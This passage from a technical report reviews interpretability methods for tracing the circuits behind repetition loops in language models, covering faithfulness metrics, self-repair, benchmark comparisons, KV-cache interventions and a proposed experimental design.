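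Parameter decomposition tries to write a model's weights, rather than its activations, as a sum of simpler components, so that only a few are needed on any given text. In some versions, one component can include weights from both attention heads and MLPs, so a copying head and the neurons that amplify it could form a single component. A researcher could then test whether removing that component stops the repetition. The early demonstrations used very small models, so it isn't yet clear how well the method would work on a model like Gemma-2B.

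Circuits can also be made easier to find by training a model so that most of its weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, so there are far fewer possible edges to search. Barez and colleagues class this method, weight-sparse training, as interpretability by design. If a weight-sparse model fell into loops, researchers might be able to trace the whole circuit responsible. That circuit would show one way a transformer can produce loops, but a model with ordinary weights could use a different one.

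### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Three tests can show how good an explanation a circuit is, whichever method found it. Let $F(C)$ be the average lead of the expected token when circuit $C$ works normally and everything else has reference activations. $F(M)$ is the lead in the full model $M$, and $F(\varnothing)$ is the lead when everything has reference activations.

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces on its own:

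$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it reproduces none of the behaviour. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit is incomplete and produces a stronger loop than the model does. For example, if the loop token leads by 5 logits in the full model but by 8 in a circuit that leaves out the suppressing heads, and $F(\varnothing) = 0$, faithfulness is 1.6.

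Wang and colleagues used a simpler version, $|F(M) - F(C)|$. It was 0.46 for their circuit of 26 heads, which reached 87% of the full model's average logit difference.

Completeness asks whether the circuit still matches the model after further damage. For every set of components $K$ in the circuit, the difference

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "without $K$". Suppose that either of two heads can sustain a loop, and a proposed circuit contains only head 1. The circuit is perfectly faithful. But removing head 1 stops the circuit from looping, while the full model continues with head 2, so the circuit is incomplete.

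Minimality asks whether every component is needed. For each component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is necessary because of redundancy. If the circuit contains both heads, removing either one alone changes nothing, but each matters once the other is gone.

Wang and colleagues' circuit passed the minimality test, although some heads accounted for only about 1% of the original lead. It also passed the completeness test when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the difference between circuit and model reached 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original lead. Even this carefully studied circuit left out much of what the model can do. A repetition circuit that passes only the faithfulness test could therefore be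 missing whole backup routes.

Overlap with a known circuit does not show that a new circuit is faithful. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG both produced circuits that overlapped strongly with known ones, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful on many tasks. Leaving out a few edges can matter a great deal if the signal has to pass through them. A proposed repetition circuit therefore still needs to be tested for faithfulness, even if it contains many known induction heads and repetition neurons.

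### How self-repair distorts ablations

Wang and colleagues' circuit was hard to complete partly because other heads took over when some were removed. Removing all three heads that copy "Mary" to the output reduced the lead by only 5%.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this compensation on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They removed single heads by replacing their outputs with outputs from unrelated text, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect (DE), which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

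$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. For some tokens, the model did better without the head.

Part of this compensation comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the final residual stream, so the model divides it by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the scale is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, the change in the logit without any other compensation is

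$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a scale that falls by about 2%, the result is $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. Normalisation alone offsets more than half of the head's effect. In a loop, the repeated token often has a very high logit, so the distortion could be large. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warn against treating the figure as precise.

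Neurons also contribute, through what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from responding, so the logit falls by only 0.3. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

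Anti-erasure is a connection from a head to a neuron that weakens the head's effect. Induction heads in GPT-2 Small activate neuron 2378, which reduces the model's confidence. This neuron also dampens the heads' effect, but it does so by rescaling all the logits. Ablating induction heads can therefore underestimate how strongly they promote a loop, because it also switches off neurons that were suppressing the loop.

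The neurons that compensate also vary from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens. A search that averages over many loops could miss neurons that compensate on only some tokens.

Ablation is still useful for finding circuits despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires identifying the important components, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. A partial loss in the measured effect seldom changes which ones those are, but it does make percentages unreliable.

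Researchers can reduce the distortion by holding the normalisation fixed and using path patching instead of ablating whole components. Rushing and Nanda also advise against setting activations to zero, because this changes the size of the stream most. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, zeroing its output reduced the scale every time, while substituting its output from unrelated text reduced the scale 91% of the time. Hiraoka and Inui's main ablation set neurons to zero, so it is worth repeating with a replacement that changes the size of the stream less.

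Researchers can also measure compensation during a loop by removing an induction head twice, once with all later heads and neurons free to respond and once with them held at their normal looping values. The difference between the results is the combined effect of the later components' responses. Letting only the repetition neurons respond would then show whether they amplify or oppose the head's signal.

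### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared the main search methods on a common benchmark. Its circuit-finding track includes the "Mary" task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. They measured faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, where $C_k$ contains a share $k$ of the model's edges, and combined the results in two scores:

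$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures any difference from the full model, so a circuit also scores worse if it outperforms the model because it lacks components that work against the task. CMD is more suitable for explaining a repetition loop, since heads and neurons that resist repetition are part of the explanation.

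They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit and tested whether each method could find it. In the table, lower CMD and higher recovery of the known circuit are better. The mean is over the eleven combinations of model and task.

| Method | CMD, "Mary" task, GPT-2 Small | CMD, "Mary" task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Mean CMD | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending the prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
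| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Gradient scores for whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Reading connections without intervening | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow for most models | 0.28 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended prompts performs best on average. On CMD, its lead over plain EAP is very small, and EAP would be slightly ahead without the result for the "Mary" task in Qwen. The choice between edges and whole components made a much larger difference, though partly because the benchmark includes all of a component's outgoing edges, which makes circuits of whole components large.

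The method that identifies connections without intervening compares one component's output with another's input, so it resembles decomposing a neuron's input. It did well on the known circuit, but its CMD was worse than random in three of the eleven combinations. Similarity between vectors is therefore a reasonable starting point for a search, but weak evidence on its own.

Patching every edge did worse than random scores on the known circuit, which is surprising because patching measures the effects that the gradient methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They also note that testing edges one at a time can miss what happens when several change together. A repetition circuit with backup heads could have the same problem.

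A separate part of the benchmark tested how well different units represent a known concept, such as the position of the right answer. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the model's activations, while directions trained specifically for the concept did best. So a graph of features is not necessarily more accurate than a graph of heads and neurons, even if it is easier to read.

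*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry to a competition based on the benchmark, builds on these results by exploring combinations of several search methods. Combining them might help if they miss different edges.

The benchmark's circuits mostly consist of attention heads and whole MLPs, and its term "neuron" means any single coordinate of an activation vector. The results support using EAP-IG to find which heads feed which MLPs, but they don't show how well it identifies individual neurons among the thousands in a layer.

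The tasks also have a known right answer, so researchers have an obvious quantity to measure. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) applies the benchmark's methods to anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. Before searching for a circuit, the researchers had to choose a measure and check that it tracked anchoring in the model's behaviour.

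## Applying circuit methods to a loop that unfolds over many tokens

Researchers study the "Mary" task by measuring one prediction at the end of a prompt, but a loop involves many predictions. After the model predicts a token, the program appends it to the text and uses the longer text as the next input. When a 25-token cycle repeats forty times, the model makes a thousand predictions, each from a different input.

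### From one prediction to a whole generation

A component can have little effect on any one prediction and still determine how long a loop lasts. Suppose the model continues the loop with probability 0.999 at every token, and ablating a neuron lowers this to 0.99. The difference is easy to miss at a single position, but over ten cycles of 25 tokens it reduces the chance that the loop survives from 78% to 8%. Such small effects might explain why, in the smallest Gemma 4 model, the layers that most affect the next loop token aren't the ones where edits prevent loops.

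When the ablated model generates freely, its text no longer matches the original once it picks one different token, so comparing the two position by position means little. If the loop ends, it may be because the neuron had sustained it, or because one changed word gave the model something new to write about.

With teacher forcing, researchers can feed the model a recorded looping text and read its prediction at every position without adding those predictions to the text. This shows how a component affects each step of the loop, but not what the model would write after leaving the loop, so a study of loops also needs experiments in which the model generates its own text.

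*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) takes a theoretical approach. It starts from the calculation inside a single attention head and follows it through the layers and through repeated generation. In the limit, generation becomes a first-order Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one. The paper connects repetition to the chain's attractors, the states it settles into. The chain describes the whole process, but researchers would still have to find the heads and neurons that produce it in a trained model.

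### When a loop can no longer end

Chen and Wang's work on locking connects single predictions to the survival of a loop. While a loop continues, the researcher knows its text in advance, so one teacher-forced run gives every probability needed. The probability $Q_n$ of completing one more cycle, which determines how long the loop survives, is a product over the cycle's $P$ tokens. If $q_{n,i}$ is the probability that the decoding rule picks token $i$ after $n$ complete cycles, then

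$$Q_n = \prod_{i=1}^{P} q_{n,i}$$

In one case Chen and Wang tested, the formula gave a survival probability of 0.786 and actual sampling gave 0.789. A researcher could therefore repeat the calculation with a head or neuron ablated to find out how much sooner the loop would end. The method doesn't work before the loop starts, when the model could still continue in many ways.

Some decoding rules depend directly on the gap between the logit of the loop token, $z_u$, and that of its strongest rival, $z_r$:

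$$G = z_u - z_r$$

Greedy decoding continues the loop whenever $G$ is above zero. Min-p sampling discards every token whose probability is less than a fraction $\beta$ of the highest one, so the loop token is the only one left when $G$ exceeds $\ln(1/\beta)$, which is 2.3 logits for $\beta = 0.1$. Top-p sampling depends on the loop token's probability, which varies with the number of weaker rivals as well as with $G$. Circuit methods can explain what contributes to $G$, and the sampling rule determines how a change in $G$ would affect the text.

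Chen and Wang measured how the preference for the loop token, expressed as log-odds, $\ln(q/(1-q))$, grows over 200 repetitions of sentences, dialogue lines, lists and code. By the end, the median for ordinary sentences ranged from about 6 in Llama-3.2-3B (a probability of 0.998) to 18 in Gemma-2-9B.

The typical token had a probability above 0.9 after one repetition, but half of the sentences had every token above 0.9 only after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model. Until every token in the sentence is highly probable, the model can still leave the loop at the least probable one. A circuit search that averages over the whole cycle could therefore explain the many positions where the model was unlikely to leave and miss the one where it might.

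A loop can also reach the length limit without locking. Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B each write 360 structured outputs, such as tables and JSON records. When they sampled at temperature 0.6 without discarding any tokens, 53 of Qwen's outputs and 40 of Llama's looped until the 3,000-token limit. With the developers' recommended settings, the numbers were 59 and 54. A loop with a small chance of escape at each cycle may still last for a few thousand tokens, so the survival probability is more informative than whether the loop has locked.

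Experiments with repetition penalties indicate how strongly the model favors repetition. DRY, a penalty common in software for running models locally, lowers the logit of any token that would extend an exact match with earlier text. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match, but matches can't extend across characters such as newlines and colons.

Chen and Wang inserted colons into repeated sentences at different intervals. With 6 tokens between colons, the penalty can't exceed 4.3 logits, and 61% of the locked sequences stayed locked. With 8 tokens, the penalty can reach 13.1 logits, and 0.2% stayed locked. A circuit whose removal lowers the loop token's logit by only one or two would therefore poorly explain why these repetitions persist.

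They also added a penalty that grows each time a continuation occurs, regardless of colons and newlines. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, this reduced loops from 167 with DRY alone to 34, none of which reached the length limit. The penalty changes the logits after the network has computed them, so its success doesn't show how the model produces the loop.

### Comparing the same point in successive cycles

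Researchers can compare a model's activations at the same point in successive cycles of a loop. Duan and colleagues did this for a token such as "But" in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. As the loop went on, the cosine similarity between the activation vectors at successive occurrences rose to nearly 1, and the vectors became almost equal in length. The entropy of the model's predictions also fell sharply when the loop began.

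If late cycles are almost identical inside the network, a circuit found in the tenth cycle may also describe the twentieth. But this similarity can't identify the circuit, because when the whole residual stream is nearly the same in every cycle, most heads and neurons will repeat their outputs, including those that don't help sustain the loop.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, compared the outputs of attention and of the MLP separately in every layer. (The first author also led the survey that repeated the induction head toxicity theory.) For a loop with period $P$, their basic measure is

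$$D_\ell = \text{mean}_{t,c}\;\big|\Delta_{\ell,c}(t+P) - \Delta_{\ell,c}(t)\big|$$

where $\Delta_{\ell,c}(t)$ is what the attention or MLP of layer $\ell$ adds to coordinate $c$ of the residual stream at position $t$. A small $D_\ell$ means that the layer adds nearly the same thing in every cycle. They divided the average for looping outputs by the average for normal ones and looked for a layer where this ratio was low and the measure changed little over the next few layers.

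Zhang and colleagues induced loops with attacks, such as altered images or suffixes optimised to make the model repeat itself. They kept only outputs in which a cycle of one or two tokens occurred at least ten times in a row. In a vision-language model, a text model and a reasoning model, the method always selected one of layers 0 to 3 for these loops and one of layers 9 to 18 for normal outputs. They conclude that the repetition signal emerges in these shallow layers and that the residual stream carries it forward. That would place the start of repetition well before the late layers, where Hiraoka and Inui found the most repetition neurons.

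The result for the shallow layers has a simpler explanation. In a loop, the method compares positions that hold the same token. Normal text usually has no repeating period, so there the method compares neighbouring positions, which mostly hold different tokens. Shallow layers depend strongly on the current token, so their outputs should differ much less between the compared positions in a loop, even if these layers play no part in causing it.

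Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out with five harmless outputs in which a model described an image and then repeated a word ten times, as instructed. The results resembled those for normal text. However, the method compares positions one cycle apart only if the repeated sequence covers more than half of the output. In the two examples they show, the repeated word accounts for 10 of 25 words and 10 of 23, so the method would have compared neighbouring positions in these outputs too. The control therefore doesn't exclude the simpler explanation.

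Their interventions are better evidence that early layers matter. At the selected layer, they reduced 5% of the residual stream's coordinates by about 73%. In three vision-language models, the average loop rate over eight combinations of model and attack fell from 85.5% to 28.5%, a drop of 57 percentage points that they report as a 57% reduction. Average accuracy on normal questions fell only from 80.5% to 80%.

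In one model, the researchers also replaced the selected coordinates in looping runs with values from normal runs. This stopped 80% of the loops, while replacing an equal number of random coordinates stopped 40%. When they instead added the difference between looping and normal runs to the normal runs, none looped, though the output broke down. The loops therefore depended partly on these coordinates, but changing them wasn't enough to start a loop.

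Each pair of inputs in this test differed only in the attack suffix, so restoring normal values in the first layer may remove the suffix's effect before it reaches the components that sustain the loop. In one example, the normal output was "hello" five times, and the restored model also produced five and stopped. The intervention may therefore have restored the model's ability to stop more than it disrupted copying.

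Even if early layers contribute, the study doesn't identify a circuit. The intervention reduces everything that earlier components have written to the selected coordinates, so it doesn't show which heads or neurons are involved. Suppressing single heads worked less well than suppressing the layer's whole attention output, so the results don't support the idea that one early head is responsible.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the layer selected for one attack depended on which tokens could be compared. It was layer 12 when they allowed comparisons only between neighbouring tokens, and layer 1 when they allowed a distance of two or more tokens. Using the wrong period can therefore lead researchers to a different part of the network.

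### Removing the repeated text from the cache

Another way to study the process is to change which earlier tokens the model can use. During generation, a program stores the keys and values that attention heads have computed for earlier tokens. This store, the KV cache, saves the program from recomputing them at every step. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, propose that some heads lock onto the most recent, repetitive part of the text and that the cache then reinforces the loop. (This is a different group from the one that measured the self-reinforcement effect in 2022.)

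Their argument for why such a loop is stable uses rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding the distance between tokens. With this encoding, the attention score $s_{t,i}$ between positions $t$ and $i$ depends on their queries, their keys and the distance between them. If the queries and keys repeat every $P$ tokens, moving both positions back by one cycle changes almost nothing:

$$s_{t,i} \approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

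The heads therefore divide their attention within the repeated text in almost the same way in every cycle. This argument explains how a loop could persist once the internal states have become periodic, as Duan and colleagues observed, but not how they became periodic.

Duan and colleagues describe a related pattern in their models, where the heads attend mostly to the beginning of the text and the most recent tokens during a loop. Once the recent text repeats, these heads receive little information that could lead the model out of the loop.

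Xu and colleagues tested their account by removing the repeated text from the cache. Their program, LoopGuard, checks for low variety in the output, high compressibility and persistently high confidence. When it detects a loop, it keeps the first 32 tokens and a sparse selection of the rest, and discards the repetitive end. The table shows the share of outputs that looped on two tasks designed to cause loops. In one, the model has to produce strictly formatted data, and in the other it has to correct and expand its own text repeatedly.

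| Task and model | Full cache | Keep the tokens with the most attention | LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatted data, Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Formatted data, Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Repeated correction, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 99.8% | 2.7% |
| Repeated correction, Llama-3.2-1B | 94.7% | 100% | 2.3% |

Pruning the cache at every opportunity, whether or not a loop had begun, still left 79.8% of outputs looping, so the benefit doesn't come simply from disturbing the model. Since only attention heads read the cache, the results support the idea that attention to the repeated text helps sustain these loops.

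These results don't show that the cache itself causes the loops. Reusing a complete cache gives the same result as recomputing every key and value, apart from rounding, so the model would have looped with a full cache or no cache. The cache is a more plausible cause when a program discards part of it. A program that keeps only the tokens with the most attention may preserve the repeated text and remove the alternatives, which would fit the slightly higher loop rates on the correction task.

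Xu and colleagues also score the final output with the same variety and compressibility thresholds that LoopGuard uses to detect loops, which may make LoopGuard look more successful than it is. Removing text from the cache affects every head that would have read it and every neuron that depends on those heads, so the experiment can't distinguish a circuit made only of heads from one in which heads feed neurons.

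### A proposed experiment

The studies above follow the loop over time without tracing connections between particular heads and neurons. Path patching can trace those connections, but it is usually applied to a single prediction. An experiment could combine the two approaches. The design below is this report's own synthesis, not a published protocol.

The researcher would first collect a few hundred natural loops on many topics, each with at least twelve cycles, and set aside some topics for the final test. The prompts should differ, because different random seeds for the same prompt tend to produce similar loops. The researcher should save the exact tokens, because the same prompt may not loop again. Lazaridis and colleagues had to exclude two looping outputs from Gemma 4 31B that didn't loop when they reran them in different software. A second collection would contain the same cycles without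 the preceding text, so the researcher can compare natural and prompted repetition.

Each looping text needs a control of equal length in which other text replaces the earlier occurrence of the cycle. For "I love oranges . I love", the control might be "They sell apples . I love". For later cycles, the researcher would replace all the earlier copies with different sentences of the same length. A second control, "I love lemons . I love", keeps the match but changes the token to copy. Comparing the loop with both controls separates the effect of having a match from the effect of copying "oranges" in particular.

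The search for edges would cover three stages separately:

- **Before the onset.** The relevant prediction is the one that starts the second cycle. A head that copies what followed the current token has a match there only if the token before the first cycle is the same as the one that ends it, such as a full stop. Since there may be no earlier occurrence to replace, the control is a continuation of the same passage that did not loop, cut to the same length.
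- **The second cycle.** The model now has one earlier copy to follow. A handover from the passage to copying heads should begin around this stage.
- **Late cycles, from about the tenth on.** The model has many copies, and its internal states have probably become nearly periodic.

The researcher would compare only corresponding positions across cycles, such as "love" in the second cycle with "love" in the tenth. A fixed 30-token window mixes different parts of the cycle unless the period divides 30. The patches would also have to cover earlier positions, because the previous-token head acts at the earlier copy.

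The researcher should measure the gap $G$ between the cycle token and its strongest rival. Mahaut and Franzon's contrast score assigns part of a similar gap to each head, but measuring $G$ at the end of the whole network would also include indirect effects. The rival should be the same token in the original and patched runs, because otherwise the gap could change when a different token becomes the strongest rival. The researcher should report both the average gap across the cycle's positions and the smallest.

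For each stage, a gradient method such as EAP-IG would shortlist edges, and path patching would test them. The candidates should include heads and neurons that oppose repetition.

The researcher would then freeze the circuit and test it on the topics set aside at the start. Tests with teacher forcing would show whether the circuit is necessary and sufficient for the gap. The researcher would also let the model generate freely, once with the circuit ablated from the beginning and once with it ablated only from when the loop starts, to see whether the circuit affects how often loops start, how long they last, or both.

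The baseline would be random circuits with the same numbers of heads, neurons and edges in the same layers. Lazaridis and colleagues compared each Gemma 4 edit with five random ones. An edit with no special effect would still come out best of the six about one time in six. With 19 random circuits, the chance would be one in twenty.

### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about what happens to the gap when the researcher replaces parts of the network's activity with control activations.

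| Account | Replace the repetition neurons' output | Replace the induction heads' output | Replace only what these heads pass to these neurons | Further evidence for the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons only | Large drop | Little change | Little change | The same few neurons matter in loops on unrelated topics |
| Heads only | Little change | Large drop | Little change | The heads raise the loop token's logit without the help of neurons |
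| Heads feeding neurons | Large drop | Large drop | Most of the drop from replacing the heads' whole output | The neurons become less active when the heads' output is replaced |
| Distributed features | Small drop for any few neurons | Depends on what activates the features | Small drop for any few neurons | One direction in the residual stream controls loops on unrelated topics |
| Several mechanisms | Differs between kinds or stages of loop | Differs between kinds or stages of loop | Differs between kinds or stages of loop | A circuit from prompted loops or late cycles fails on natural loops or at the onset |

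If natural repetition has no defined circuit, selected sets of components should do no better than random sets on natural loops, though they might do better on prompted loops.

Zhang and colleagues' survey already describes repetition neurons as downstream of induction heads and amplifying the copying signal. It cites experiments in which Doan, Hiraoka and Inui ablated both the neurons and the heads but did not measure the connection between them. The third row of the table shows what result that measurement would have to give to support the survey's description.

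To illustrate the calculation, suppose that in the tenth cycle the cycle token's logit is 8 higher than the next-highest logit.

| What the researcher replaces with control activations | Gap in logits (invented) | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 | – |
| The induction heads' whole output | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Only what these heads pass to the repetition neurons | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| What these heads pass to an equal number of random neurons in the same layers | 7.7 | 0.3 |

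The share of the heads' effect that passes through the repetition neurons is

$$\frac{8 - 4}{8 - 2} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 67\%$$

Random neurons account for only 5%, so this result would support the idea that the heads feed the repetition neurons. The remaining third could pass through other neurons or go directly to the logits. The two shares may not be independent, because neurons respond nonlinearly and later components may compensate. If the repetition neurons opposed the loop, as neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small may do, replacing their input could raise the gap above 8, which would make their share negative.

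The loop might continue even with these edges patched. With only one competing token, a logit gap of 4 gives the loop token a probability of 0.98, so top-p sampling at 0.9 would still always choose it.

### Loops that differ between models

A circuit found in one model may not exist in another, even if both were trained on the same text. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested 17 models on 96 random pairs of tokens. Starting from each pair, the model repeatedly chose the most probable next token given only the last two, and Vera Zúñiga counted how many runs ended in a single token repeating forever.

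In four sizes of Pythia, between 37% and 80% of the runs settled on a token that repeated by itself, usually the newline. In three sizes of GPT-Neo, another family of transformers trained on the Pile, at most 5% did. The two larger GPT-Neo models also often reached the newline, but they rarely stayed on it. It was the most common endpoint in both, and in the largest, 59% of runs ended there but fewer than 4% settled on a token that repeated by itself.

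This suggests that neither a model's training data nor its size fully determines whether it loops. The families also differ in their tokenizers and training schedules, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause. It also provides little evidence about loops of whole sentences. When Vera Zúñiga let the models see the last 16 tokens, four of the six had no runs that ended on a self-repeating token.

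Models also differ in which kinds of loop they produce. Duan and colleagues separated loops of digits from loops of statements. On their difficult problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, fell into loops of digits 17% of the time and loops of statements 45% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, the figures were 19% and under 1%. If a researcher pooled all the loops from each model, any difference between the models' circuits might reflect only their different mixtures of loops. The proposed experiment should therefore compare models on loops of the same kind.

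### Controls that make the text unnatural

Replacing earlier copies of a sentence with unrelated sentences removes the repetition, but it can also make the next token harder to predict. A model can reasonably predict another copy after ten copies of "I love oranges .", but it may have little basis for predicting what follows ten unrelated four-token sentences. Patching in activations from the unrelated text could therefore lower the gap by making the model more uncertain in general, and the search might then select components that have little to do with repetition.

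A researcher could reduce this problem by having the model write the replacement sentences and checking that they are about as predictable as normal text. Punctuation and line breaks should stay where they were, since some heads attend to them strongly. Edges that appear with several different controls would be better candidates for the circuit than edges that appear with only one.

Harmless repetition, such as a song's chorus, would be another useful control, but it should match the loops in length and period. Comparing the last line of the chorus with the same point in an endless loop could show what allows the model to stop. A comparison with non-repetitive text would not show this.

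### Stopping a loop without finishing the answer

An intervention that stops the repetition may still not produce a useful answer. Lazaridis and colleagues examined 181 Qwen3.5-4B outputs that a second loop detector had flagged. Editing 100 neurons removed the detected repetition from 111 of them, but 54 of those still ran to the length limit. Training on preferred tokens removed it from all 181, but 113 still didn't finish. The model may have stopped repeating itself exactly but continued making the same failed attempt in different words.

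An intervention can also replace one loop with another. In Chen and Wang's free-generation tests, DRY eliminated loops with long stretches between newlines, colons and similar characters, but the number of loops whose longest stretch was at most five tokens rose from 70 to 83. Some of these outputs would pass a test that checks only whether the original loop continues.

Suppressing repetition can harm tasks that require it. DRY reduced the success rate from over 90% to about 10% when Chen and Wang asked two models to repeat given sentences or paragraphs. It also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, probably because derivations often repeat expressions. Ablating a copying circuit could cause similar failures.

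For these reasons, the free-generation test should record whether each output ends naturally, whether the answer is correct and complete, and whether the model can still repeat text on request. Correctness isn't a fair test of the circuit when the model lacks the necessary knowledge, so the test should include questions that the model answers fully in some runs but loops on in others.
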